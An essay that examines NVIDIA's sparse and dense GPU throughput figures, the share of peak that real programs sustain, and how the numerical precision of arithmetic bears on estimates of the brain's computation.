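| Product | What NVIDIA prints | Dense figure |
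|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 3,958 teraFLOP/s, with an asterisk | 1,979 |
| Blackwell Ultra rack, FP8 | 720 petaFLOP/s, with the footnote only in a reseller's copy | 360 |
| GB10, FP4 | 1 petaFLOP/s | 0.5 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 "inference" | 50 petaFLOP/s, labelled sparse | 35, printed as "training" |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17.5 petaFLOP/s, labelled dense | 17.5 |

AMD's MI300 generation can skip zeros in the same pattern, which again doubles throughput in theory (Jarmusch, Vitz and Chandrasekaran, 2026, *Execution-Centric Characterization of FP8 Matrix Cores, Asynchronous Execution, and Structured Sparsity*). AMD lists separate dense and sparse peaks for these chips. Google lists one peak per format for its TPUs, with no doubled figure for skipping zeros.

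### Rubin's 50 and 35 petaFLOP/s

NVIDIA was late to add the sparsity label to Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s. An earlier version of its table, which Wccftech reproduced, and a July 2026 copy of its datasheet both have footnote marks on the training rows but none on the inference row. In a technical post from the same month, NVIDIA describes the figure as 50 petaflops of "sparse NVFP4 performance", but repeats it a few paragraphs later without the word "sparse".

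SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, at first mistook a sparse figure for a dense one, reporting "50 PFLOPs of dense FP4 compute". In September 2025, the firm's *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) gave 50 as the sparse figure and 33.3 as the dense one, a ratio of 1.5. NVIDIA has since put the dense figure at 35, which lowers the ratio to 1.43.

When Rubin launched in January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) compared its 50 petaflops with Blackwell's 10. Tom's Hardware reported this as a fivefold gain for inference, and also reported a 3.5-fold gain for training. The fivefold gain compares a sparse figure for Rubin with a dense one for Blackwell. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast when both figures are dense (35 against 10) and 2.5 times as fast when both are sparse (50 against 20). *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an analysis from the same month, noted that NVIDIA had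 not published a breakdown of either claim, and guessed that most existing programs would run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on Blackwell Ultra.

Rubin's sparse peak is only 1.43 times its dense peak, so it carries out fewer operations per second at its sparse peak than at its dense peak, whereas an H100 carries out the same number at both. If Rubin skips half of the operations counted in its 50 petaFLOP/s sparse figure, its Tensor Cores perform 25 petaFLOP/s, against 35 in dense work. NVIDIA's specifications don't explain the drop. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, SemiAnalysis, 2026), Rubin runs sparse multiplications at twice the dense rate, but that would give 70 petaFLOP/s. Either the gain per clock tick is less than twofold, or NVIDIA assumed a slower clock for the sparse figure.

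So the figure of 50 applies to NVFP4 matrix multiplications in which one matrix has the 2:4 pattern, and it includes the skipped half of the operations. It doesn't require the model's weights to have been pruned, because Rubin can also create the pattern while the model is running. NVIDIA calls this "adaptive compression" on its page about the platform.

### Compressing attention scores at run time

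Language models use an operation called attention to determine how much each word in a text should draw on the others. (Strictly, they work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) For each word, the model computes a score against every word it can draw on. A step called softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the model uses the shares to take a weighted average of numbers it has stored for each word. In its July post, NVIDIA gives the following as one use of Rubin's sparsity:

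1. The Tensor Cores compute all the scores with an ordinary dense multiplication.
2. The GPU compresses the scores to the 2:4 pattern, keeping two of every four and recording their positions.
3. It applies softmax only to the scores it has kept.
4. The Tensor Cores multiply the resulting shares by the stored numbers and skip the gaps. The output is a full matrix, so the rest of the model needs no change.

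How much this changes the result depends on the scores. Suppose four words have scores of 4, 1, 3 and 0. Softmax gives them shares of 70, 3, 26 and 1 per cent. If the chip keeps only the two highest scores, their shares become 73 and 27 per cent, and the weighted average stays nearly the same. But if all four scores are equal, each word should get 25 per cent, and instead two get 50 per cent and the other two get nothing.

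This method also can't bring the whole of attention up to 50 petaFLOP/s, because the multiplication in step 1 is dense and as large as the one in step 4. If both ran in NVFP4 at their peak rates, 35 petaFLOP/s for step 1 and 50 for step 4, the combined rate would be 41 petaFLOP/s, still counting the skipped operations.

NVIDIA applies run-time sparsity to other parts of the model too. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the company claimed in August that Rubin can skip near-zero values throughout the main layers of a language model, that most models need no retraining for it, and that users turn it on with a flag.

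There is little evidence yet on how this affects accuracy. In July, Ibarra and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data, and that throwing away half the attention scores was "not obviously free". They also thought that the first Rubin speed measurements, by the cloud company CoreWeave, did not use the feature. A month later, at Hot Chips, NVIDIA showed benchmark results in which sparse models stayed close to dense ones, and a pair of nearly identical images. ServeTheHome described the images as one handpicked data point. The benchmark results are better evidence, but they come from NVIDIA, which sells the chip.

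### What pruned models keep and gain

The accuracy record for pruned weights is longer and mostly good. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* reports that networks for a wide range of tasks kept their accuracy when researchers trained them, pruned them to 2:4 and then repeated the training. Repeating the training doubles the training time, and the benefit comes only when the network is in use. The paper leaves open how well the method works on models already trained to the limit of their capacity. Because part of attention involves no weights, the paper also suggests pruning the values a network computes as it runs, which Rubin now does.

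In later work on image models, accuracy with 2:4 sparsity varies with the pruning method. *Advancing Weight and Channel Sparsification with Enhanced Saliency* (2025) compares methods on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which labels between 76.4 and 77.5 per cent of images correctly with 2:4 weights. One method is 0.4 percentage points more accurate than another but needs almost twice as much training computation. *Global Vision Transformer Pruning with Hessian-Aware Saliency* (2021) found no loss of accuracy from 2:4 pruning in an image model that had already been pruned.

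Yet Ibarra and colleagues say that "nobody used" 2:4 weights, because doing so meant pruning a model and training it again. Given the research, that is an exaggeration, but having to prune and retrain is a good reason for the owner of a finished language model to leave the weights dense.

The gains in speed are also smaller than the datasheets suggest. Jarmusch and colleagues cite results from NVIDIA's A100 generation in which 2:4 sparsity made the training of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast overall. Sparsity speeds up only part of the work in running a whole model. If a fraction f of the running time goes to multiplications that become twice as fast, the total time falls to 1 − f/2 of what it was. The model would run 1.2 times as fast if f were a third, and about 1.8 times as fast if f were 90 per cent.

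Jarmusch and colleagues' own measurements, on AMD's MI300A, were worse still. Across 60 configurations, sparse FP8 multiplications ran at 0.97 to 1.02 times the speed of dense ones. They attribute this to AMD's software library, which takes 3.5 to 5.8 microseconds to prepare each sparse multiplication, whatever its size. That explanation makes sense for small matrices, where skipping half the work saves less than a tenth of a microsecond.

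That explanation doesn't work for the largest matrices. Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 takes 1.1×10^12 FLOP, or 3.7 milliseconds at the 300 teraFLOP/s they assume for the chip. Skipping half of those operations should save about 1.8 milliseconds, roughly 500 times the shorter preparation times, but they put the saving at 4.6 microseconds. Something else must have limited the speed of the sparse runs. Perhaps the library never used the chip's sparse instructions.

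They also found speed-ups of 1.6 to 1.76 for some rectangular matrices, which is hard to reconcile with the flat result across the 60 configurations. When several multiplications ran at once, each sparse one was 1.3 times as fast as its dense counterpart, which they attribute to less competition for cache and memory. But four sparse multiplications together reached only 234 gigaFLOP/s, less than a thousandth of 300 teraFLOP/s. The tests are therefore better evidence about AMD's software and memory system than about what its matrix units can do with zeros.

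A hobbyist's test of the GB10 measures the circuits much more directly. In the forum thread *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, the owner of a DGX Spark describes a program that runs Tensor Core instructions back to back on numbers already in the chip's registers, with no memory traffic. It reached about 511 teraFLOP/s dense and 1,014 to 1,022 sparse. Other owners who ran it at normal clock speeds got 973 to 1,008 sparse.

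The program counts each sparse instruction as twice the operations of a dense one, as NVIDIA does. It shows that the two instructions take the same time, so the advertised doubling is real in that sense. The chip still carries out only about 5×10^14 operations per second. With memory access included, the best dense FP4 matrix multiplication in the thread reached about 375 teraFLOP/s.

### The case for counting skipped work

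There is a reasonable argument for using the sparse figure when a model already has the 2:4 pattern. Its user cares how soon the chip will finish, not how many multiplications it performs. For that model, a GB10 can match a dense chip with twice its dense peak, at least while memory supplies data fast enough. If retraining has restored the model's accuracy, the result loses nothing of value from the skipped multiplications.

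The argument for doubling depends on the model as well as the chip. Most models have dense weights and gain nothing from the doubling unless a chip like Rubin can safely create zeros at run time. The count is also generous. The pruned row in the example has four weights left and takes four multiplications, the same as an ordinary row of four weights, which NVIDIA would count as four. Counting the pruned row as eight makes sense only if it is as useful as the original eight weights. By the same logic, a chip that skipped fifteen of every sixteen multiplications could be rated at sixteen times its real speed.

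The factor of two from sparsity is small compared with the width of Carlsmith's range for the brain, but it can determine whether a chip is reported as matching his central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. The DGX Spark's peak of 1 petaFLOP/s with sparsity equals that estimate, and its dense peak is half of it. One H100 in BF16 is just under the estimate at 989 teraFLOP/s dense and almost twice the estimate at 1,979 teraFLOP/s with sparsity.

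### A factor of 59 that should be 30

The doubling also appears in research on hardware trends. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in computing, has a page on how much faster chips run with narrower number formats. It gives the H100 as an example of a large speedup, "59x faster in INT8 than in FP32".

The data on the same page give a ratio of 30, not 59, with the H100 listed at 2×10^15 OP/s in INT8 and 6.7×10^13 FLOP/s in FP32. The 59 matches NVIDIA's datasheet if the INT8 figure with sparsity, marked by an asterisk, is divided by the FP32 figure, which has no asterisk (3,958 ÷ 67 = 59). The dense INT8 figure gives 1,979 ÷ 67 = 30. Epoch AI's dataset also has the dense values for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and for the A100 in INT8, so the error appears to be limited to the sentence. The page's average gains over FP32, about 11 times for 16-bit matrix arithmetic and 13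 times for INT8, are probably unaffected.

Using the ratio of 59 to predict how much faster a brain model would run in INT8 would overstate the H100's gain by a factor of two. The error would be far larger for Blackwell Ultra, where NVIDIA cut back the INT8 units and the ratio in Epoch AI's data is only 2.

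## How much of each peak figure do programs reach?

Hardly any program keeps every arithmetic unit busy on every clock tick, so nearly all fall short of even the dense peak. A program's sustained throughput is the rate it achieves. Large matrix multiplications on recent NVIDIA GPUs usually sustain at least half of the dense peak, but generating text for one user on an H100 sustains less than one per cent of it.

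### Slower clocks and idle units

A peak figure assumes a fixed clock speed. A GPU that nears its power limit lowers its clock, and its throughput falls in proportion. For example, an H100 running at 1.4 GHz instead of 1.83 GHz could do at most 757 teraFLOP/s in BF16 rather than 989. Matrix units draw a lot of power at full rate, so the clock is most likely to drop during the work the peak figure describes. This is probably why NVIDIA rates the B200 lower in the server with the lower power limit.

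The shape of a matrix can also leave units idle. A program divides the result of a multiplication into tiles and gives each streaming multiprocessor one tile at a time. A 1,536 × 1,536 result divided into 128 × 128 tiles has 144 of them. The H100 has 132 multiprocessors, so it finishes 132 tiles in the first round and 12 in the second, leaving the other 120 multiprocessors idle. Two rounds have room for 264 tiles, so the chip reaches at most 55 per cent of its peak. An 8,192 × 8,192 result has 4,096 tiles, which take 32 rounds, and the limit rises to 97 per cent. On AMD's MI300A, Jarmusch and colleagues found FP8 throughput up to 16 per cent lower with a 4:1 shape than with a square one.

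Programs also spend time on steps other than matrix multiplication. For n × n matrices, the work of multiplying them grows with n³, while the work of steps that handle each entry once grows with n², so those steps take a larger share of the time when the matrices are small. In the FP64 emulation program by Mazumder and colleagues, the multiplications took about half of the running time on a B200 at n = 8,192, but at least three quarters at n = 32,768. If the multiplications ran at 60 per cent of peak, the whole program would average about 30 per cent of peak at the smaller size.

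### 295 FLOP for every byte

With its memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, the H100 stays busy in BF16 only if a program does

989×10^12 ÷ 3.35×10^12 ≈ 295 FLOP per byte.

A program that does fewer FLOP per byte than this has to wait for data, and its throughput is at most the memory bandwidth multiplied by its own FLOP per byte. Reaching the H100's dense FP8 peak takes 591 FLOP per byte, because the arithmetic is twice as fast as in 16-bit formats but the memory bandwidth is the same. An FP8 number takes up one byte instead of two, however, so the requirement per number doesn't change.

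Multiplying two large n × n matrices easily meets this requirement. It takes 2n³ FLOP, and the chip has to move at least 3n² numbers, because it reads two matrices and writes one. In BF16 that is 6n² bytes, so the program does n/3 FLOP per byte. On an H100, n must therefore be at least about 890. At n = 8,192 the program does 2,731 FLOP per byte, nine times the requirement.

This assumes that the chip reads each number from main memory only once, which requires it to keep parts of the matrices in its cache until it has finished with them. Mazumder and colleagues found that this assumption failed at n = 16,384 with the standard tile order in one NVIDIA library, because the program went through more data than the cache could hold before reusing the same numbers. Changing the order made their INT8 program faster on the B200.

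Multiplying a matrix by a single vector reaches a much smaller share of the peak. The chip uses each weight for one multiply-accumulate, which is 2 FLOP per 2-byte BF16 weight, or 1 FLOP per byte. At that ratio, an H100's memory bandwidth limits it to 3.35 teraFLOP/s, or 0.34 per cent of its peak. FP8 doubles both the achievable rate and the peak, so the share stays the same.

A language model writing for one user does mostly this kind of multiplication, because it produces one token at a time and rereads its weights for each one. A model that uses 70 billion FP8 weights per token must read 70 gigabytes each time, which takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds, so the model can't produce more than 48 tokens per second, however fast the matrix units are.

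Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read a weight once and use it for all of them. With BF16 weights, an H100 would need to serve about 295 users at once to reach its peak on these multiplications. Attention gains less, because the numbers the model stores for one user's text usually can't be reused for another's.

### Have low-precision peaks outgrown memory?

According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, NVIDIA lowered Rubin's listed bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second in early September 2026 without announcing the change, but left the sparse NVFP4 figure at 50 petaFLOP/s. The table shows how many FLOP each chip must do per byte to reach its dense peak.

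| Format | H100, 3.35 TB/s | Rubin, 22 TB/s | Rubin, 19.2 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, vector | 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| BF16 | 295 | 182 | 208 |
| FP8 | 591 | 795 | 911 |
| FP4 | – | 1,591 | 1,823 |

From the H100 to Rubin, peak arithmetic throughput outgrew memory bandwidth in FP8 but not in BF16. Bandwidth grew 5.7-fold, using the lower figure, while the BF16 peak grew fourfold and the FP8 peak 8.8-fold. BF16 programs are therefore less likely than before to be limited by memory bandwidth, and FP8 programs are more likely to be.

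The peak for each chip's fastest format grew almost 18-fold from the H100 (FP8) to Rubin (FP4). The switch to FP4 offsets part of that growth, because an FP4 number takes up half a byte and the same bandwidth therefore carries twice as many. To reach the peak, a program had to do 591 FLOP per number fetched on the H100 and must do 911 on Rubin, a rise of about half, or nearer three quarters with NVFP4's block scale factors included. Low-precision peaks have therefore grown faster than memory bandwidth, but by much less when measured per number than per byte.

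The eight-GPU server lost more bandwidth than the rack did. TechRadar reports that NVIDIA cut the server's total bandwidth from 176 terabytes per second to 130, but its dense NVFP4 peak only from 280 petaFLOP/s to 270. The server now has to do 2,077 FLOP per byte to reach its peak, up from 1,591.

### Measured shares by format

Mazumder and colleagues give the most useful comparison across formats because they tested several on the same GPUs. They multiplied square matrices of size 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 on a B200, a B300 and an RTX PRO 6000. For FP64, they timed NVIDIA's standard library routine, which uses the chip's actual FP64 units. For the narrow formats, they timed the multiplication step inside their emulation program. They compared each rate with the datasheet's dense peak.

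| Format | GPU | Share of dense peak |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | all three | at least 75% |
| INT8 and FP8 | all three | at least 50% |
| FP4 | B200 and RTX PRO 6000 | at least 50% |
| FP4, through CUTLASS | B300 | under 33% |
| FP4, through cuBLASLt | B300 | 48% at n = 8,192, 52% at n = 16,384 |

A low share of peak can reflect the software as much as the chip. CUTLASS and cuBLASLt are both NVIDIA software for matrix multiplication. On the B300, CUTLASS delivered less than 5 petaFLOP/s in FP4, which is below the chip's FP8 peak, while cuBLASLt delivered up to 7.8 petaFLOP/s.

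The true shares of peak on the B300 may be somewhat higher. The paper's FP4 peak of 15 petaFLOP/s comes from the total for a rack, but the GPU tested was the server version. If NVIDIA runs the server version 10 per cent slower than the rack version, as it does with the B200, the share rises from 52 to 58 per cent.

The B300 has so few FP64 units that they are easy to keep supplied with data, so the high share in FP64 doesn't mean that the units are better designed. Three quarters of the chip's FP64 peak is only about 0.9 teraFLOP/s. The difference in shares still affects comparisons between formats. If a narrow format reaches half of its peak and FP64 reaches all of its own, a hundredfold gap between the peaks becomes a fiftyfold gap in practice. Apart from the slow FP4 runs on the B300, these tests rule out a correction much larger than this factor of two for big matrix multiplications.

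Jarmusch and colleagues report much lower shares for AMD's MI300A, at 13.7 per cent of peak in FP8, 12.1 in FP64 and 10.4 in FP32. They were testing how throughput grows as the chip is given more work. The largest run had 256 wavefronts, which are groups of 64 threads that the chip runs together. By the paper's count, the MI300A has 240 compute units with four matrix engines each, or 960 engines. If each wavefront kept one engine busy, only 256 of the 960 would be in use, and the chip could reach at most 27 per cent of its peak. The test therefore shows how poorly a small job uses a large chip, but gives little evidence of what a large FP8 job would achieve.

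In the test of matrix shapes, the paper gives about 4,200 gigaFLOP/s for FP8 and describes this as a low double-digit percentage of peak, but it is 1.4 per cent of the 300 teraFLOP/s that the paper assumes elsewhere.

### Training and text generation

NVIDIA's results on the MLPerf benchmark show that large-model training can speed up by much less than the rise in peak throughput. NVIDIA reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs using NVFP4 completed the training test for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, in 64.6 minutes. That was 1.9 times as fast as 512 ordinary Blackwell GPUs using FP8 in the previous round, but the peak per GPU was three times as high, at 15 petaFLOP/s in NVFP4 compared with 5 in FP8.

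If the two runs did the same amount of arithmetic, the NVFP4 run's share of peak was 63 per cent of the FP8 run's. For example, if the FP8 run reached 40 per cent of its peak, the NVFP4 run reached 25 per cent. We would expect the same result if the work that took 71 per cent of the FP8 run's time became three times as fast and the rest stayed the same. The whole difference can't be attributed to the format, because the runs used different chips and NVIDIA had more time to improve its software for the second.

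The step from BF16 to FP8 loses less of the increase in peak throughput. Jarmusch and colleagues cite earlier work in which FP8 made training 50 to 75 per cent faster than BF16, while the peak figure doubles.

When a language model processes a prompt, it can handle many tokens together and use each weight many times, but it generates its output one token per user at a time. NVIDIA now sells a separate chip for the generation stage, the Groq 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026), it has only about 500 megabytes of memory but can read it at about 80 terabytes per second, four times Rubin's bandwidth. NVIDIA claims that adding these chips raises throughput per megawatt 35-fold on trillion-parameter models. Even a much smaller gain would be hard to explain if Rubin's peak arithmetic rate limited the generation stage.

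NVIDIA's forecasts for Rubin also show larger gains than the increase in peak throughput. Its product page projects up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 rack, and training with a quarter of the GPUs, while Rubin's dense FP4 peak per GPU is 3.5 times the GB200's. In its January post on the platform, NVIDIA (2026) says that performance depends on how efficiently a data centre moves data and handles long texts, as well as on a server's peak compute. That could reasonably explain gains above 3.5 times, but the figures are the seller's own projections.

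### Three runs on Aurora

Whole supercomputers show the same dependence on the program. Three finalists for the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for high-performance computing, ran on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, using nearly the same number of nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine). A lecture slide, *Precision vs. Flop/s Performance*, compares their results.

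| Program | Formats | Nodes | Sustained exaFLOP/s | Sustained teraFLOP/s per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum calculations of electrons in materials (Zhang and colleagues) | FP64 | 9,600 | 0.71 | 74 |
| Light acting on quantum materials (Razakh and colleagues) | FP64, FP32 and BF16 | 10,000 | 1.87 | 187 |
| AERIS, a model of the Earth's weather and climate (Hatanpaa and colleagues) | FP32 and BF16 | 10,080 | 10.2 | 1,012 |

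The rates differ by a factor of 14, but the programs do different work, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of precision, although the slide presents it that way. The programs may also differ in how much of their time goes to matrix multiplication, how often they wait for memory and how much data the nodes exchange. A test of precision alone would run one program twice, changing only the format. The totals for the mixed runs also count BF16 operations and wider ones equally, so 10.2 exaFLOP/s isn't 14 times as much of the same arithmetic.

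In these runs, Aurora's sustained speed varied by program, even among programs written to use nearly the whole machine, so comparisons with the brain vary too. At AERIS's per-node rate, one node matches Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, while at the FP64 program's rate, 14 nodes are needed.

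## What numerical precision does a brain estimate assume?

Most brain estimates don't specify a number format. Carlsmith gives one for only part of his. When he estimates the arithmetic needed to model a signal crossing a synapse, he guesses that 8 bits would be adequate, and he writes the result for his simplest model as 10^13 to 10^15 "(8-bit) FLOP/s". He then says he won't keep specifying the precision. His wider range of 10^13 to 10^17 is in FLOP/s with no stated precision, and he compares it with a 16-bit peak for the V100 and an FP64 measurement for Fugaku.

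The 8-bit guess applies to a single operation, adding a synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage when a spike arrives. Carlsmith reasons that the addition needs only enough bits to tell apart the strengths and voltages that occur in a brain, and that 16 or 32 bits are far more than enough. Whether he is right depends partly on how finely graded synapses are and on whether the model must also solve equations for the neuron's voltage.

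### Bit widths in older estimates

Two of the older estimates that Carlsmith reviews include a bit width, but neither width describes how precise the arithmetic has to be.

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1996) counted 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times per second, and treated every spike at a synapse as one bit. That gives 10^14 bits per second. Large supercomputers used 64-bit words, so he divided by 64 and got about 1.6×10^12, which he called "about one teraflop". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) counted 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5×10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second.

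Assuming more bits of precision lowers Freitas's estimate and raises Bostrom's. With 8-bit words, Freitas would have estimated 1.25×10^13. If we apply both methods to the same 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, Freitas's gives 1.6×10^12 and Bostrom's gives 5×10^14, 320 times as much.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does, gives estimates from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Carlsmith also lists these in plain FLOP/s. On precision, he cites the roadmap's review of how many bits each synapse stores, which is a different quantity from the numerical precision of an operation.

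### The energy limit in different formats

Carlsmith also uses bit widths in his energy-limit method, and the answer depends on them directly. The method starts from Landauer's principle in physics, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. The calculation for 8-bit arithmetic is as follows.

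1. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, erasing a bit costs at least 1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10^-21 joules.
2. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which pays for at most about 7×10^21 erasures per second.
3. An 8-bit FLOP starts with two 8-bit numbers and leaves one, so it erases at least 8 bits. That allows 7×10^21 ÷ 8 ≈ 9×10^20 FLOP/s.
4. A real multiplier also erases its intermediate results. In the most efficient digital design that Carlsmith cites, multiplying two n-bit numbers erases 8n² bits, or 512 for 8-bit numbers. That allows about 1.4×10^19 multiplications per second.

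Carlsmith gives rounded results for 4 and 8 bits. The same arithmetic extends to wider numbers.

| Bits per number | FLOP/s if each erases only n bits | Multiplications per second with known digital multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8×10^21 | 5.5×10^19 |
| 8 | 8.8×10^20 | 1.4×10^19 |
| 16 | 4.4×10^20 | 3.4×10^18 |
| 32 | 2.2×10^20 | 8.5×10^17 |
| 64 | 1.1×10^20 | 2.1×10^17 |

The last column falls 256-fold between 4 and 64 bits, for the same reason that wide multipliers take up so much silicon. At 64 bits, the limit is only about twice the top of Carlsmith's range. (It would be a little higher for FP64, because a floating-point circuit multiplies only the 53 significant bits.)

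These limits apply to an ideal digital computer with the brain's power supply, and they bound the brain only if its operations resemble FLOPs, which they may not. A computation that keeps its inputs can in principle avoid most erasures. Analogue circuits can also multiply with far fewer components than digital ones, which is why Carlsmith gives little weight to the multiplier figures.

He is more persuaded by arguments based on the energy that the brain's own machinery uses. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and the brain breaks down at most about 2×10^20 ATP molecules per second. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP, which would put the limit below 2×10^19 FLOP/s. This argument doesn't involve a number format, so anyone comparing the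 result with a chip still has to choose one.

### How many strengths can a synapse have?

If a synapse can have only a few distinguishable strengths, a model gains nothing from storing each strength in 32 bits. Carlsmith cites Bartol and colleagues (2015), who estimated that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable sizes (2^4.7 ≈ 26). That count depends on their criterion for telling sizes apart, under which an ideal observer could tell whether a signal was above or below a threshold 69 per cent of the time. Requiring twice the distance between neighbouring sizes would halve the count to 13 and reduce the information to 3.7 bits. But 4.7 bits is a minimum, and they did not estimate a maximum.

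Other estimates are lower. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) suggests a few bits per synapse. Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) cite experiments in which synapses had as few as two distinguishable strengths, though they also cite work that found finer gradations. None of these numbers is above 8 bits.

Some figures in this literature measure memory capacity instead. One value that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, about 1 bit per synapse, comes partly from theoretical models of associative memory, in which a network stores patterns and later recalls them. This is the amount of information the whole network can recall, divided by the number of synapses. A computer may need more than one bit to store the strength of each synapse in such a network.

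The number of bits per synapse also doesn't determine how precisely a computer has to add up a neuron's inputs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 synapses, and the strength of each is a whole number from 0 to 31, which takes 5 bits to store. If the average strength is 15.5 and every synapse transmits a spike, the total is 15,500, which takes 14 bits to store exactly.

But synapses are unreliable. The chance that a spike makes a synapse release its chemical signal ranges from below 10 per cent to above 90 per cent. If each of the 1,000 synapses transmits half the time and the strengths are spread evenly, the total averages 7,750 and typically varies by about 285 from one occasion to the next. Only about 54 steps of that size fit into the full range, so the total carries just under 6 bits of useful information. This agrees quite well with the neuroscientist Christof Koch (1999), who doubted that a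 neuron's voltage has more than 100 levels that can be distinguished despite the noise, or between 6 and 7 bits.

The computer needs more than 6 bits to do the additions. A 6-bit total that covers the range up to 16,384 moves in steps of 256. The largest single input is 31, which rounds to zero, so the total would stay at zero however many spikes arrived. In this example, the strengths need 5 bits, the running total needs 14, and the final result warrants about 6. Chips that multiply narrow numbers and add the products in a wider format suit this calculation.

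A group of low-precision synapses can also represent a quantity at higher precision. A thousand synapses, each with the same two possible strengths, can have 1,001 different total strengths, which is about 10 bits. Two-strength synapses are therefore weak evidence that the brain as a whole computes at low precision.

The noise might be useful to the brain, in which case a model would have to include it. Carlsmith guesses that this would add few FLOPs, since the pattern of random release looks simple to imitate. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in more complicated ways. Either way, modeling the noise would take extra operations and random numbers, with no obvious need for wider number formats.

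### Which 8 bits?

Carlsmith's "8-bit" could mean INT8 or FP8, which suit different quantities. INT8 has 256 equally spaced values, so it can represent a voltage with 100 equal steps. FP8 with three fraction bits has only eight values between one power of two and the next, so near the top of the voltage range, neighbouring values are about a sixteenth of the range apart, or about six of those 100 steps.

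FP8 may be precise enough for synaptic strengths. With eight values per doubling, it can distinguish 26 sizes spaced by equal ratios if the largest is at least about ten times the smallest.

The choice between INT8 and FP8 also affects the peak figure, because NVIDIA has cut back its INT8 units. FP8 is 30 times as fast as INT8 on Blackwell Ultra and 70 times as fast on Rubin, so the number of these chips that matches an 8-bit brain estimate depends heavily on which format the comparison uses.

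### Artificial networks with 8 and 4 bits

Artificial neural networks provide a more direct test, because researchers can reduce a network's precision and measure how much worse it performs. There is good evidence, at least from the vendor, that trained networks can run in 4 bits. NVIDIA reports that 4-bit versions of four language models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion weights) to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion), met the accuracy thresholds of the MLPerf inference benchmark.

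Training in low precision is harder. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) covers 272 notable models whose training format could be identified. In May 2025, BF16 was the norm and FP8 was emerging. Epoch AI expected FP8 to become standard by about 2028 if adoption followed the earlier pattern, and described keeping 4-bit training stable as an unsolved problem.

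A few months later, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) made that difficulty look smaller. It compared a 12-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 with the same model trained in FP8. The two had nearly the same error in predicting text throughout training, with a small gap opening late. They scored about the same on most tests, although the NVFP4 model was slightly worse at coding. Switching to higher precision for the last part of training narrowed the gap in prediction error.

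The comparison is with FP8, so it doesn't directly measure what 4-bit training loses against 16 bits. It also doesn't establish how well the method works in general. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (October 2026), which compares training methods on medium-sized language models, leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs, later stages of training or other 4-bit formats.

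"4-bit training" also uses more than 4 bits for some numbers. Besides the wider running sums, training programs usually keep a master copy of the weights in a wide format such as FP32, because each training step changes a weight only slightly. In BF16, for example, the next value above 1 is about 1.008. If a training step should raise a weight from 1 to 1.001, BF16 rounds the result back to 1, and the weight is still 1 after a thousand such steps. The program can instead round at random, moving the weight up to 1.008 in about 13 per cent of cases and leaving it at 1 in the rest, which gives the right change on average.

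A synapse with 26 sizes has the same difficulty recording small changes. Some theorists have proposed that synapses have hidden variables, which build up slowly before the strength changes. Benna and Fusi (2016), for example, model a synapse with several variables that change at different speeds. Carlsmith reports that Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) gave each synapse in an artificial network 30 extra variables, and the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long. If real synapses work like this, a brain estimate that includes learning needs more bits per synapse than the measured sizes suggest, even if most of the arithmetic can still be done at low precision.

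### What is a 4-bit operation worth?

A 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, and we would like to know how much less. Researchers have tried to measure this with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training in low precision works like training a smaller model. The general form is

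L = A × N_eff^-α + B × D^-β + E, with N_eff = N × f(P).

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and P is the number of bits. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the data. f(P) is the fraction of its weights that the model effectively keeps at P bits, and it rises towards 1 as P grows.

A function with this behaviour is f(P) = 1 − e^(−P/γ), where γ measures how sensitive the model is to precision. If γ = 3, a value chosen only for illustration, then f(16) = 0.995 and f(4) = 0.736. A 4-bit model with a billion weights would be about as good as a 16-bit model with 740 million. The number of multiplications per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so each 4-bit operation would be worth 0.74 of a 16-bit one.

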